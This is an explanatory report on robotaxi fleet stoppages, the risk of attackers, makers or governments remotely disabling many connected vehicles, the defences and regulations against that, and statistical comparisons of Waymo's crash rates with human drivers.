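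This would help most when a car misreads the road. It would have done less on 20 December, when the cars had detected that the signals were dark and were waiting for confirmation. A monitor could make such an evening worse. Every car in a fleet has the same monitor, so an unusual event across a city could set off hundreds of alarms at once, and any the cars could not resolve would go to the control centre. The simpler onboard program is therefore the more valuable part of the design.

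### A stoppage with a different cause

San Francisco's next big stoppage came on 4 July 2026, after Waymo had made its changes. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock that followed the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and dark signals had little to do with it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several cars ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. One resident sat in the traffic for two hours. The mayor then asked the state for tighter rules on the company, according to KQED.

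The December remedies, new software for dark junctions and more remote staff, were of little use here because they could not recharge batteries. Withdrawing cars from the area beforehand would probably have helped, and the date of the fireworks was known in advance. Fixing the cause of the last stoppage protects a fleet only against that cause, whereas limiting the number of cars in a crowded area and having enough tow trucks to clear them would help with many kinds of stoppage.

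After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argued that regulators should demand proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals and phone networks and block streets at the same time, and tow trucks would be stuck in the same traffic as the robotaxis. Koopman and Cummings both wanted regulators to require additional permits once a company's fleet passed a certain size.

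## Could someone else take control of many vehicles at once?

The robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped by accident, as far as anyone has established, but someone could try to cause the same result deliberately. Attackers might break in, the companies that make or run the vehicles might misuse their access, and governments might order those companies to act. All three threats depend largely on the companies' access, because an attacker would try to steal it and a government would demand its use.

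As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone hijacking a driverless fleet, so the evidence about deliberate takeovers comes from demonstrations, simulations and ordinary connected vehicles with drivers.

### How far each route reaches

Someone who attacks vehicles through a network can take control of many at once, whereas a car thief has to take them one at a time. How many the attacker can control depends on how they get in.

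| Route | What somebody who misused it could change | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The software that drives the car, until somebody replaces it | Every vehicle that installs the update |
| The company's servers | Bookings, maps, permitted areas, orders to stop or return to the depot | Every vehicle connected at the time |
| Remote assistance link | Advice and suggested paths | A few cars, unless the intruder controls the whole system |
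| Messages between vehicles | Data about nearby traffic | Vehicles within radio range or at one junction |
| Misleading signs or markings | How the software interprets the road | Cars that pass that spot |

Updates are the most serious route because they can change how a car drives as well as where it goes. The company's servers are the next most serious. If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud, an attacker could have caused the same stoppage by disabling the servers, without controlling any of the cars.

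Remote assistance gives an intruder less power as long as the car can reject bad advice. Auto.cz's *Jsou robotaxi podvod?* reports that Waymo's safety chief told a US Senate hearing that the car always remains responsible for the driving and treats staff advice as one more input. Senator Ed Markey objected that having people overseas influence American vehicles created a large cybersecurity risk. An intruder with one worker's account could mislead only the cars that asked that worker for help, but one with access to the system behind all the accounts might mislead hundreds of cars during a blackout.

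Researchers have fooled image-recognition software with altered road signs since about 2017. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, but cars with the same software may all misread it the same way, whereas human drivers would vary in how they read it.

### What attackers have done

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Wired journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway in St Louis. They operated the radio and wipers, then cut the car's drive so that it slowed to a crawl in traffic. In a car park, they also disabled the brakes. They had got in through the entertainment system, which had its own mobile connection and was linked to the systems that control the car's movement.

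Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days and mailed owners a USB stick with corrected software. The researchers had warned the company months earlier, and nobody is known to have used the flaw to harm a motorist. The demonstration involved only one car, but it mattered because a single design error had left more than a million vehicles open to the same intrusion.

A cruder attack has already disabled many cars. In 2010 more than 100 people in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. According to Wired, their dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could immobilise them if the buyers missed payments, and police arrested a former employee on suspicion of misusing the system. The devices could not stop a moving car. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in the cars, because the dealer had already installed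 a way to disable them remotely.

### False messages in a line of cars

Cooperative driving gives attackers a route that robotaxis do not yet have, because each vehicle acts on data from others. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine cars in a single lane, travelling at up to 36 km/h with a minimum time gap of 1.5 seconds. Each car received the position and speed of up to three cars ahead, calculated a safe acceleration for following each one, and used the lowest. The researchers then simulated several attacks on the fifth car.

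| Change to the fifth car | Result |
|---|---|
| Cars ahead appear 80 metres further away than they are | It hits the fourth car after 53 seconds |
| Cars ahead disappear from its data | It hits the fourth car after 43 seconds |
| Cars ahead appear to travel at a tenth of their speed | The sixth car reaches the 600-metre mark 3.9 seconds late |
| It is forced to brake at 2 m/s² for ten seconds | The sixth car reaches the 600-metre mark 11.4 seconds late |

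When the researchers attacked three cars at once, the eighth car hit the seventh within five seconds, and the fifth hit the fourth after 25 seconds. They concluded that attacks that make a car speed up are much more dangerous than those that slow it down.

These results assume that the simulated attacker controlled both the car's own sensors and its radio messages, so no accurate reading could contradict the false data. A car with working radar would have detected the car in front and braked. The results therefore show what a fully compromised car could do, but not how easily a false message alone could cause a crash.

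The simulation also had long gaps and no reaction times, which made slowing down look harmless. It would be more dangerous in a platoon travelling at 120 km/h with 6-metre gaps and an agreed braking limit of 6 m/s². If an attacker made one car brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind could manage only 6, the second car would hit the first about two seconds later, at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, even if it responded within a tenth of a second. At short gaps, one car that breaks the agreement can cause a collision by slowing down as well as by speeding up.

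Electric cars may also withstand attacks better than cars with combustion engines. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on cars with adaptive cruise control on a ring road, varying the share of cars with the system and whether the attacked cars were next to each other. The electric cars kept steadier speeds and gaps and recovered faster. Li and colleagues caution that such models may not directly represent real attacks.

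### How many stopped cars would jam a city

An attacker could do harm by stopping cars, without causing any crashes. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), the physicist Skanda Vivek and colleagues calculated the effects of disabling cars at random in Manhattan during rush hour. Stopping 20% of the cars would freeze traffic across the borough, and stopping 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through promptly.

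They used percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network breaks into separate pieces as its links fail. A simplified example with invented figures shows why disabling a second 10% of cars does so much damage. Suppose each city block has two lanes with 20 cars in each, and two disabled cars side by side close the block. With 10% of cars disabled, the chance that both cars in a side-by-side pair are disabled is 1 in 100, and about 18% of blocks close. With 20% disabled, the chance is 4 in 100, and about 56% of blocks close. On a large square grid, drivers can no longer cross the city once roughly half the blocks have closed at random. The city is therefore badly congested with 10% of cars disabled, and split into disconnected areas with 20% disabled.

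No robotaxi fleet makes up close to a tenth of a large city's traffic, but the connected cars of one big manufacturer might. The risk of citywide gridlock therefore currently comes more from connected cars with drivers than from driverless ones. The estimate could be too high, because drivers can push a dead car aside, or too low, because an attacker could target bridges and main junctions instead of stopping cars at random. An empty robotaxi without manual controls would be harder to move than the research and its simplified grid allow for.

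Vivek and colleagues suggested dividing cars among separate networks, so that no single intrusion could reach enough of them to block a city.

### What makers can already do

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to shield them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that VDL's bus could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics, and that connection gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures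 out.

Yutong denied this, and electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) quotes the company as saying that nobody could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration through its software systems. That does not contradict Ruter's finding, since cutting a bus's power would stop it without controlling any of the three. But The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that the company also calls a remote shutdown technically impossible, which does conflict with Ruter's account. Ruter's account is the better evidence because Ruter examined a bus, but it found only that a remote shutdown was possible and found no attempt to carry one out.

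Yutong cites an audit that the accountancy firm EY carried out in September 2026 for Movia, a Danish transport agency. Yutong scored top marks on several benchmarks, including compliance with UN cybersecurity rules. Those rules mainly protect vehicles from intruders, so a manufacturer can comply with them and still be able to stop its own buses.

Other makers have similar powers. In *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, Thubron quotes Movia's chief operating officer as saying that any electric bus or car whose software is online can, in principle, be deactivated remotely. According to OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors (GM) can stop a stolen car from restarting or reduce it to idling speed while the brakes and steering still work. Many owners would want their maker to have this power if their car were stolen. Fleet managers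 can also disable vehicles remotely through a GM service.

The concern about Yutong is that the Chinese government could order it to use its access. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Other governments could also pressure their own manufacturers, and foreign buyers would have no say. In August 2026 Norway proposed limiting purchases of public buses from countries with which it has no formal security agreement. Movia has calculated that avoiding Chinese electric buses would cost it an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. Lee Der-Horng, a transport expert at Zhejiang University, told The Straits Times that buyers should ask whether they could keep operating if the relationship with a supplier broke down.

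Preventing someone else from taking control of many vehicles at once is harder for a robotaxi service than for a bus operator. A bus that loses its link to the maker still has a driver, and a transport agency can put a firewall between the maker and its buses. A robotaxi company usually writes the driving software, runs the servers and employs the remote staff, so there is no separate owner who can block a bad instruction.

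### Defences against outsiders

A digital signature is a code that a sender calculates from a message with a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. Signatures stop a stranger from sending software updates to a fleet or posing as a car in a platoon.

A signature identifies who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. A hijacked car with a valid key could report a false position, and a thief who stole the maker's key could sign a malicious update. Signatures also don't protect against the maker, because its own updates always pass the check.

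Signatures are also secure only as long as nobody can break the mathematics behind them. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They named no algorithms, so the effect on vehicles is unknown. If cars rely on an affected method, makers would have to replace it in vehicles that may stay on the road for 15 years or more. A replacement delivered by update would have to arrive while cars could still trust the old signatures.

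A car can compare what a message reports with what its radar measures, and ignore the message if the two disagree. *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (Vyas and Dey, 2025) tested a related approach in a simulated platoon of electric cars. The attacker falsified both the acceleration data from the car ahead and a reading from the battery. The following car used a model of the car ahead to calculate what it should be measuring. When its actual measurements differed, a program trained by trial and error adjusted the power to restore the gap. This prevented collisions in the simulations. However, the attacker did not falsify the car's readings of its own speed and distance, so the method would not have stopped the attacks that Silwal and colleagues simulated.

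A car's sensors cannot check a report of a hazard beyond their range. A cautious rule would let such a report slow the car down but never make it speed up or close a gap. A false report would then cause delay, and an attacker could still use one to create a jam, but it would not remove a safety margin.

The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) recommended that avoiding a crash should never depend on access to shared external communication channels alone. Close platoons cannot follow this rule, because their gaps are too short for a car that relies only on its own sensors. With a 6-metre gap at 120 km/h, a blocked message could cause a crash even if every message sent is genuine. Supporters of close platoons have to argue either that the network can be made reliable enough to justify an exception, or that a low-speed bump is acceptable.

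In the Jeep, an intruder could get from the entertainment system to the brakes. The International Transport Forum recommended isolating safety-critical systems from everything else in hardware and software, as aircraft and railways do. Ruter found that its Yutong bus had only one connection between the outside world and its critical functions, which made the bus easy to isolate. Ruter can also delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reach the bus. It warned that the next generation of buses will be more integrated and harder to secure.

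At the Senate hearing, a Tesla vice-president said that the controls for starting, stopping and turning sit in a central layer that nobody can reach from outside the vehicle. That would prevent an intruder from steering a car in real time. But Tesla also sends its cars new driving software, and that software can improve the driving only if it crosses any barrier between the network and the driving functions.

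A company with 3,000 cars might stage a software update by sending it to 30 of them, watching for a few days, and then updating the rest in batches. This limits the damage from a mistake or an obvious attack, but it delays urgent repairs and would not catch malicious code written to stay inactive until a chosen date. Britain has dealt with the Yutong risk more strictly. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises a minister's assurance that England's 600 or so Yutong buses get their updates in workshops, not over a remote link. That suits buses, which return to a depot with mechanics, but a robotaxi company that finds a dangerous fault wants to correct every car the same night.

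### The UN rules

UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle makers to run a management system that identifies and reduces cyber risks and responds to attacks, including after production of a model has ended. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles in Britain, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that inspectors audit makers' processes and interview their staff, whereas conventional vehicle rules rely more on testing the product. Makers must also show that they manage the risks from their suppliers.

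The European Union has applied Regulation 155 to new types of mass-produced cars, buses and lorries since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. In July 2026 it extended the requirement to existing models built in small numbers. In Great Britain, both regulations became compulsory for new types on 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025), and the government plans to cover all complete vehicles from June 2027.

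Regulation 155 has a gap that matters for robotaxis, because it covers the maker's suppliers, but a company that buys automated vehicles to run a taxi service is a customer. In April 2026 Britain pointed out that an intruder in such a company's systems could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, and that the regulation does not define how to manage this risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a record of UN vehicle-rule documents. Britain proposed that makers tell operators what security the operators' workstations need, but at a meeting that ended on 1 July, the UN working group decided that the proposal needed more development. In September a UN committee adopted a separate amendment that clarifies the regulation's scope, and countries will vote on it in March 2027.

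Under Regulation 155, the maker is responsible for vehicles that are still on the road after production ends. In May 2026, Germany asked the committee what happens to these vehicles' safety if the maker goes out of business.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The United States does not apply the UN regulations, and its road-safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The strongest US rule on the subject, the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, took effect in March 2025 and concerns where the technology comes from. From the 2027 model year, it bans the import or sale of connected vehicles with certain software linked to China or Russia, including software for automated driving, as Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) explains. Similar restrictions on connectivity hardware follow by 2029.

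Since 17 March 2026, carmakers have had to certify that their systems comply. In *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, Jacobs describes how hard it is to trace code through several layers of suppliers, some of whom refuse to reveal it. Software may stay in use if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before the deadline, so Chinese firms have sold or split off parts of their business. A change of owner removes China's legal hold over the code's supplier but does not change the code.

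Polestar, an electric-car brand owned by the Chinese group Geely, can no longer sell its cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, while Volvo, also owned by Geely, has not faced a similar ban. Ford has asked for authorisation to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The problem is software installed in China, according to Bea (2026) in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*. Congress may go further with a bill that would limit Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based outside China, according to Yu (2026) in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*. A Senate defence bill would bar the prohibited vehicles from military sites after July 2027.

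The American rule makes it harder for the Chinese or Russian government to reach cars through a maker or supplier. It does little against ordinary flaws, since an American company's software can contain a mistake like the Jeep's and still comply. It also doesn't limit American makers' own access to their vehicles.

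## Are driverless vehicles safer than human drivers?

The main argument for driverless cars is that they could prevent crashes, which killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025. Of the companies running driverless cars, only Waymo has published enough data for a comparison with human drivers. Its cars have far fewer crashes that injure people, but there is not yet enough evidence to say whether they kill fewer people.

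### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compares the rate of crashes it must report to NHTSA with the crash rate of human drivers in the same places. The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles. It raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it also weights each area's rate by the miles its own cars drive there.

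| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers (approx.) | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

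The intervals can be calculated from the number of Waymo crashes by treating the benchmark as exact. They therefore account for chance variation in that number but not for a poorly chosen benchmark.

The 95% reduction in the top row could be too high, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" while it has no report. The category has only three crashes, so two more would lower the reduction to 91%.

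Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the benchmark and 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash type that is reduced by more than the total shrinks as a share of all crashes. Rear-end crashes were reduced by less than the total, so their share is larger even though Waymo has fewer of them.

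### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the comparison with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, told the police about 22% of them. They used this method instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

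That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60 to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The figures fit that explanation. More than half of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so Bay Area police probably record few minor crashes.

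The method relies on judgement, and on descriptions and mileage that Waymo supplied. Teoh and colleagues tried to err against Waymo by counting every doubtful case. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own research. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but criticised the federal system for monitoring them. Reading crash reports by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

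### How a benchmark can mislead

Federal records contain 797 Waymo crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo drives about 100 million miles in that time, so its cars have about eight crashes per million miles, twice the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. But in 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a minor bump, and NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police.

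The choice of area affects the human benchmark more than any other part of the calculation. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for human drivers across the urban area, including suburbs. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive.

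The weighting is reasonable, because people crash more often on those streets. Without either adjustment, Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, and the human rate is 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though this comparison counts every injury alleged after a Waymo crash but only human crashes reported to the police.

Critics quoted by Infobae argue that the comparison between driverless vehicles and human drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. According to Waymo, such braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight.

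Insurance data provide a better test. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

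In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, says that comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is not "apples to apples", because the cars mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly solves this problem. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. A proper correction would need human mileage by speed limit, which nobody publishes. The difference in speed limits probably affects the figure for serious injuries most, because faster crashes do more harm.

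Night driving may instead bias the comparison against Waymo. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when people crash more often. The benchmark does not adjust for this.

**Empty cars.** A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has no occupants who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. For this reason alone, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis do. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports this.

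The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it compares Waymo with drivers as they are. That is the right comparison for somebody choosing between a Waymo and an average taxi. A careful, sober driver gains less by switching, but nobody can say how much less, because no public record lists such drivers' miles separately.

**Software versions.** Koopman also argues that a company should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo answers that dividing the miles by software version would leave too few for a statistical test. The reduction in injury crashes has at least been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles, 82% at the end of 2025 and 82% again after another 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

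### Who caused the crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* sorted 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, in half of those cases while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 more, somebody hit a Waymo from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the blame was mixed or unclear.

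Counting who was to blame may understate the part driverless cars play in crashes. Waymo wrote the crash descriptions, and a driver who hits the car in front is usually at fault, even if that car braked for something that was not there. One Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and the car behind ran into it.

Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind at a 40% lower rate than they hit human-driven cars. If Waymos often braked without reason, their rate would be higher than that of human-driven cars. The estimate is based on only 13 such crashes, and its interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so Waymo may have no advantage here, but there is no sign of a large increase in these crashes.

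Neither approach separates the car's performance from that of the people who help it remotely, so a company with worse remote staff could have a worse crash record with the same software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University has objected that a company cannot claim its car is safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Waymo has answered that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice.

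### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

A crash rate needs a count of crashes and a count of miles, and no other company publishes both in usable form.

| Company | Crashes | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Reported to NHTSA, with descriptions | Published by city |
| Tesla | Reported to NHTSA, with most details removed | A total of 10 million, which may include supervised driving |
| Zoox | Reported to NHTSA, with descriptions | No usable figures |
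| Apollo Go | No public data | More than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026 |

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it withholds descriptions of what happened. At the human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, ten million miles would bring about 15. That would be enough for a rough comparison if Tesla published its driverless miles and the crash details. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes between August and March, at least one of them with a test driver aboard.

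The largest gap in the data is in China. Apollo Go has driven far enough to be compared with human drivers almost as precisely as Waymo, but the Chinese government does not release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, says that censors delete the public's posts about crashes. A good record for Waymo is not evidence that any of these companies is safe.

### How many miles would prove fewer deaths?

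Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet produces few to count. If human drivers cause λ deaths per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet drives N miles without a death is e^(−λN). That chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so

N = 3 ÷ λ.

The death rate with human drivers is 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. The human rate has been falling, which increases the distance required.

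| Human death rate | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| National Safety Council, first half of 2026 | 1.12 | 267 million |

The rates for 2024 and 2025 come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The agency's newest figure comes from Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate for the same six months because the council also counts deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after a crash. The rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so 1.10 is the better figure for now.

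Waymo's 271.3 million miles would almost have been enough to pass the test at that rate if nobody had died, but there had been at least two deaths. In January 2025 a Waymo was among the vehicles hit in a San Francisco pile-up, the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Neither Waymo was directly responsible. A third death came after the period the mileage covers. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

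If there are two deaths, the required distance rises from 3 ÷ λ to 6.3 ÷ λ, or about 570 million miles. Waymo has driven less than half that distance and says it does not have enough miles for a test of deaths alone.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, made a simpler calculation for Zipper when Waymo had driven 127 million miles. Two deaths in that distance is about one per 64 million miles, a higher rate than the roughly one per 80 million he used for American drivers. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because for a death in a two-car collision the national rate includes the miles driven by both cars, while Raifman's Waymo rate includes only Waymo's miles.

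A fairer comparison counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. If six is the true average, the chance of two or fewer is about 6%. This is encouraging but just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would have raised the chance to 15%. Many of the human crashes also happened on faster roads than Waymo uses.

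Proving that a fleet is safer than people takes far more miles if it is only slightly safer. If H is the human death rate and F is the fleet's, the fleet needs roughly 2.7 × F ÷ (H − F)² miles to have an even chance of proving that it is safer. With H at 1.10 per 100 million miles, a fleet that halves the death rate needs about 490 million miles, but one that lowers it by a fifth needs 4.9 billion. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would take over 20 years to drive 4.9 billion miles, and its software would have changed many times by then. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

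### Where the 94% comes from

Companies and officials have often said that automation could prevent most crashes because human error causes 94% of them. The figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007, which Singh (2015) summarised in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Investigators assigned each crash one "critical reason", the last event in the chain that led to it. They attributed this to the driver in 94% of cases, and to the vehicle and the surroundings in about 2% each. Singh warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

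Suppose a driver comes round a blind bend at the legal speed, looks up a moment late and hits a car that has stalled there. The critical reason is the driver's late reaction, but a wider bend, a lower limit or a more reliable engine would also have prevented the crash.

The figure also doesn't show what a machine would have done in the driver's place. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) studied this question for the IIHS in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorting the driver errors in the same survey by type. About 24% of crashes happened purely because drivers failed to see or notice something, and another 10% because they were drunk, asleep or ill. Cars with perfect sensors and no other advantage would prevent those crashes, about a third of the total. In the rest, drivers misjudged what others would do, drove too fast for the conditions or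 handled the car badly, and automated cars could make the same errors.

An industry group objected that companies would program their cars to obey speed limits and other traffic laws. Counting crashes that involved breaking those laws would raise the preventable share to around 70%. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about how cautiously companies would make their cars drive and whether passengers would accept it.

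Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that people had, not new ones its software might cause. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which an automated vehicle crashes or has to hand over control would be routine for a person.

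### Failures that crash rates leave out

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing. During the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled its software to correct the fault. The crash comparison does not count these incidents, because passing a bus without hitting a child is not a crash.

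The recall did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, that the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. A software fix could not have prevented the worker's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better that morning.

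Eleven days later, in Santa Monica, a child ran into the road from between two cars queuing outside a school, and a Waymo hit her. Waymo says its car braked from 17 to 6 mph, faster than a person could have. Her injuries were minor. It was drop-off time, and the speed limit 40 feet (12 metres) away was 15 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before she appeared, and quick braking cannot fully make up for the higher speed.

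Other cases involve a driverless vehicle stopping in traffic. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto US 101 in San Francisco and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (5 metres) to the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because, like police data on human drivers, it counts a vehicle's crash only if something touches that vehicle.

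The mileage also comes from a narrow set of conditions. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. The published comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in November, so it does not show that automated cars would be safe at the higher speeds some engineers expect. Nobody has driven passengers in dense cooperative traffic for long enough to measure a crash rate. Safe driving with ordinary gaps among human drivers does not show that vehicles travelling 6 metres apart in a platoon would be safe.

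Fewer crashes per mile may not mean fewer crashes overall, because cheap or pleasant robotaxis could add traffic. If Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than human drivers', its cars could travel about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injuries rose, which allows for many empty trips. But a ride that replaces a train journey or a walk replaces no human driving, and every mile of it adds some risk.

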